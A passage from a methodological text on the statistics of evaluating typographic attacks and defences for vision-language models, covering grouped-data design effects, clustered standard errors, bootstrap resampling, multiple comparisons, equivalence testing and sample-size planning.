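All the calculations so far assume that the images are independent. In the Disentangling set, each object appears in nine photographs, and a model that fails on one photograph of a mug will probably fail on others. If each group has *m* images and *r* is the correlation between results within a group,

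design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance. Dividing the number of images by it gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative. For 180 images of 20 objects, *m* is 9:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent images | Standard error at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 180 | 3.4 points |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 100 | 4.6 points |
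| 0.2 | 2.6 | 69 | 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 5 | 36 | 7.6 points |
| 1 | 9 | 20 | 10.2 points |

Miller's results for language models suggest which rows are realistic. In three tests with grouped questions, allowing for the groups made the standard error 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large. If the groups were equal in size, these ratios would imply correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For an accuracy drop or a comparison of defences, *r* is the correlation between the paired differences. It may be lower than in Miller's tests, because pairing already removes much of the effect of an object's general difficulty. With an *r* of 0.2, Defense-Prefix's 40-image lead on Disentangling would still be about 2.5 standard errors in the worst case.

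Shared attack words cause the same problem, since some words are much stronger attacks than others. Disentangling has eight words, each on about 20 photographs. With an *r* of 0.2, grouping by word gives a design effect of 4.8. Photographing more objects with the same eight words would reveal little about how a model handles other words. SCAM has 660 objects but only 206 attack words, an average of 5.6 photographs per word, so the words may limit its precision more than the objects do.

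Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. ImageNet-100 has 50 validation images per class, so an *r* of 0.05 gives a design effect of 3.45, and the 5,000 images are equivalent to about 1,450 independent ones. This adjustment is necessary only if the claim is about objects in general, rather than just those 100 classes.

To calculate the standard error directly from grouped pairs, let *dᵢ* be the difference for pair *i* and *D* the average difference. Miller's formula is

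standard error = √(sum over groups of [sum within the group of (dᵢ − D)]²) ÷ n

If the results in a group tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring, and the standard error grows. Researchers often seem to ignore this dependence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

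### Resampling objects and redrawing words

Miller considers the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, unnecessary for simple averages but useful for complicated designs, such as photographs grouped by both object and word. The tester draws 20 objects at random from the 20 in the set, allowing repeats, and does the same with the eight words. Each photograph is then weighted by the number of times its object was drawn multiplied by the number of times its word was drawn. If the mug was drawn twice and "desk" three times, a photograph of the mug labelled "desk" counts six times. The tester calculates the accuracy drop from the weighted photographs and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these drops form the confidence interval.

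Resampling single photographs would break up the groups and usually make the interval too narrow. Different versions of one photograph have to stay together for the same reason. TypoD has 76,930 files but only 1,570 scenes, each in 49 versions. Keller and colleagues instead use a statistical model that estimates how much each source of variation contributes. For typographic tests, the sources could be photographs, objects and words. But with only eight words, neither approach gives much information about words in general.

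A script that gives each photograph a random word adds another source of chance, because a different draw would have produced different pairings. Wang and colleagues tested their attacks on five random sets of 579 images and showed the variation between sets as error bars. A tester can also keep the photographs and redraw only the words. Averaging each photograph's result over *K* draws gives approximately

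variance of the score = (variance between photographs + average variance within a photograph ÷ K) ÷ n

In Miller's example of repeated answers from a language model, drawing two answers per question reduces the variance by a third, and drawing four reduces it by half. No number of draws can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the differences between questions remain. The same would apply to photographs, as long as shared words don't add much correlation between them.

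LVLMs can also give different answers when asked the same question more than once. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, for language models, this variation usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Asking an LVLM each question several times and averaging the results may therefore be an easy way to reduce the noise in a comparison.

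### A spread across models or seeds is something else

The number after a ± sign isn't always a sampling error. Westerhoff and colleagues report that only print succeeds in 154 ± 68 scenes, where 68 is the spread across the 87 models. Testing more models wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of scenes, because every model is tested on the same ones.

Liu and colleagues repeated their defence with four random seeds, which change the random directions they use to score attention heads. For ViT-B on PAINT's photographs, accuracy was 73.8% ± 0.0. The seed made no difference there, but the sampling error for 103 photographs is still about 4.3 points. For ViT-bigG, the average over the seeds is 75.0% ± 3.7, so the 79.6% in their main table comes from a better run than average. For ViT-H, the main table's 75.7% is slightly below the average of 77.2%.

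### Many comparisons

If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Westerhoff and colleagues tested 111 models, which form 6,105 pairs. About 305 of these pairs would differ significantly by chance even if all the models were equally robust. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The free software library *evalci* (2026) combines such corrections with paired and grouped standard errors.

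Repeated comparisons can also affect how a defence is built. Dyslexify switches off an attention head if doing so improves accuracy on attacked training images by any amount, provided clean accuracy stays within its limit. On a sample of 1,280 images, like the one Liu and colleagues used for their rerun, a net gain of one image is enough. Chance could then determine which borderline heads are switched off, which may explain why the rerun gave such different results for some models. Hufe and colleagues say that much smaller samples produced nearly the same heads in their own tests, but they don't give the sizes. Requiring a minimum gain, or a gain on two separate samples, would make the selection more stable.

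### Fixing the analysis in advance

If testers choose the main comparison, attack words, exclusions and grouping before seeing any results, they can't pick the combination that looks best. This matters especially for claims that two conditions are equal, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the test was too small.

On average across the LVLMs in SCAM, only the printed attack succeeded in 96 scenes and only the handwritten attack in 124. Handwriting lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more, with a standard error of 1.3, and McNemar's χ² is 3.6, just below the threshold. But the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 4.9 points, so a difference of four points is also compatible with the data. In an equivalence test, two attacks count as equivalent if the confidence interval, usually 90%, lies entirely within limits that the tester considers negligible. Here that interval is 0.3 to 4.5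 points, so the attacks would count as equivalent with limits of ±5 points but not with ±3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such limits in advance, because someone who sets them after seeing the results can choose limits that give either answer.

The tester can also calculate the necessary number of images beforehand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, when a share *s* of the pairs are discordant, a test needs roughly

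n = 7.84 × s ÷ δ²

If 20% of the pairs are discordant, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 160 independent images, a 5-point difference about 630, and a 3-point difference about 1,740. With a design effect of 2.6, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,500 images.
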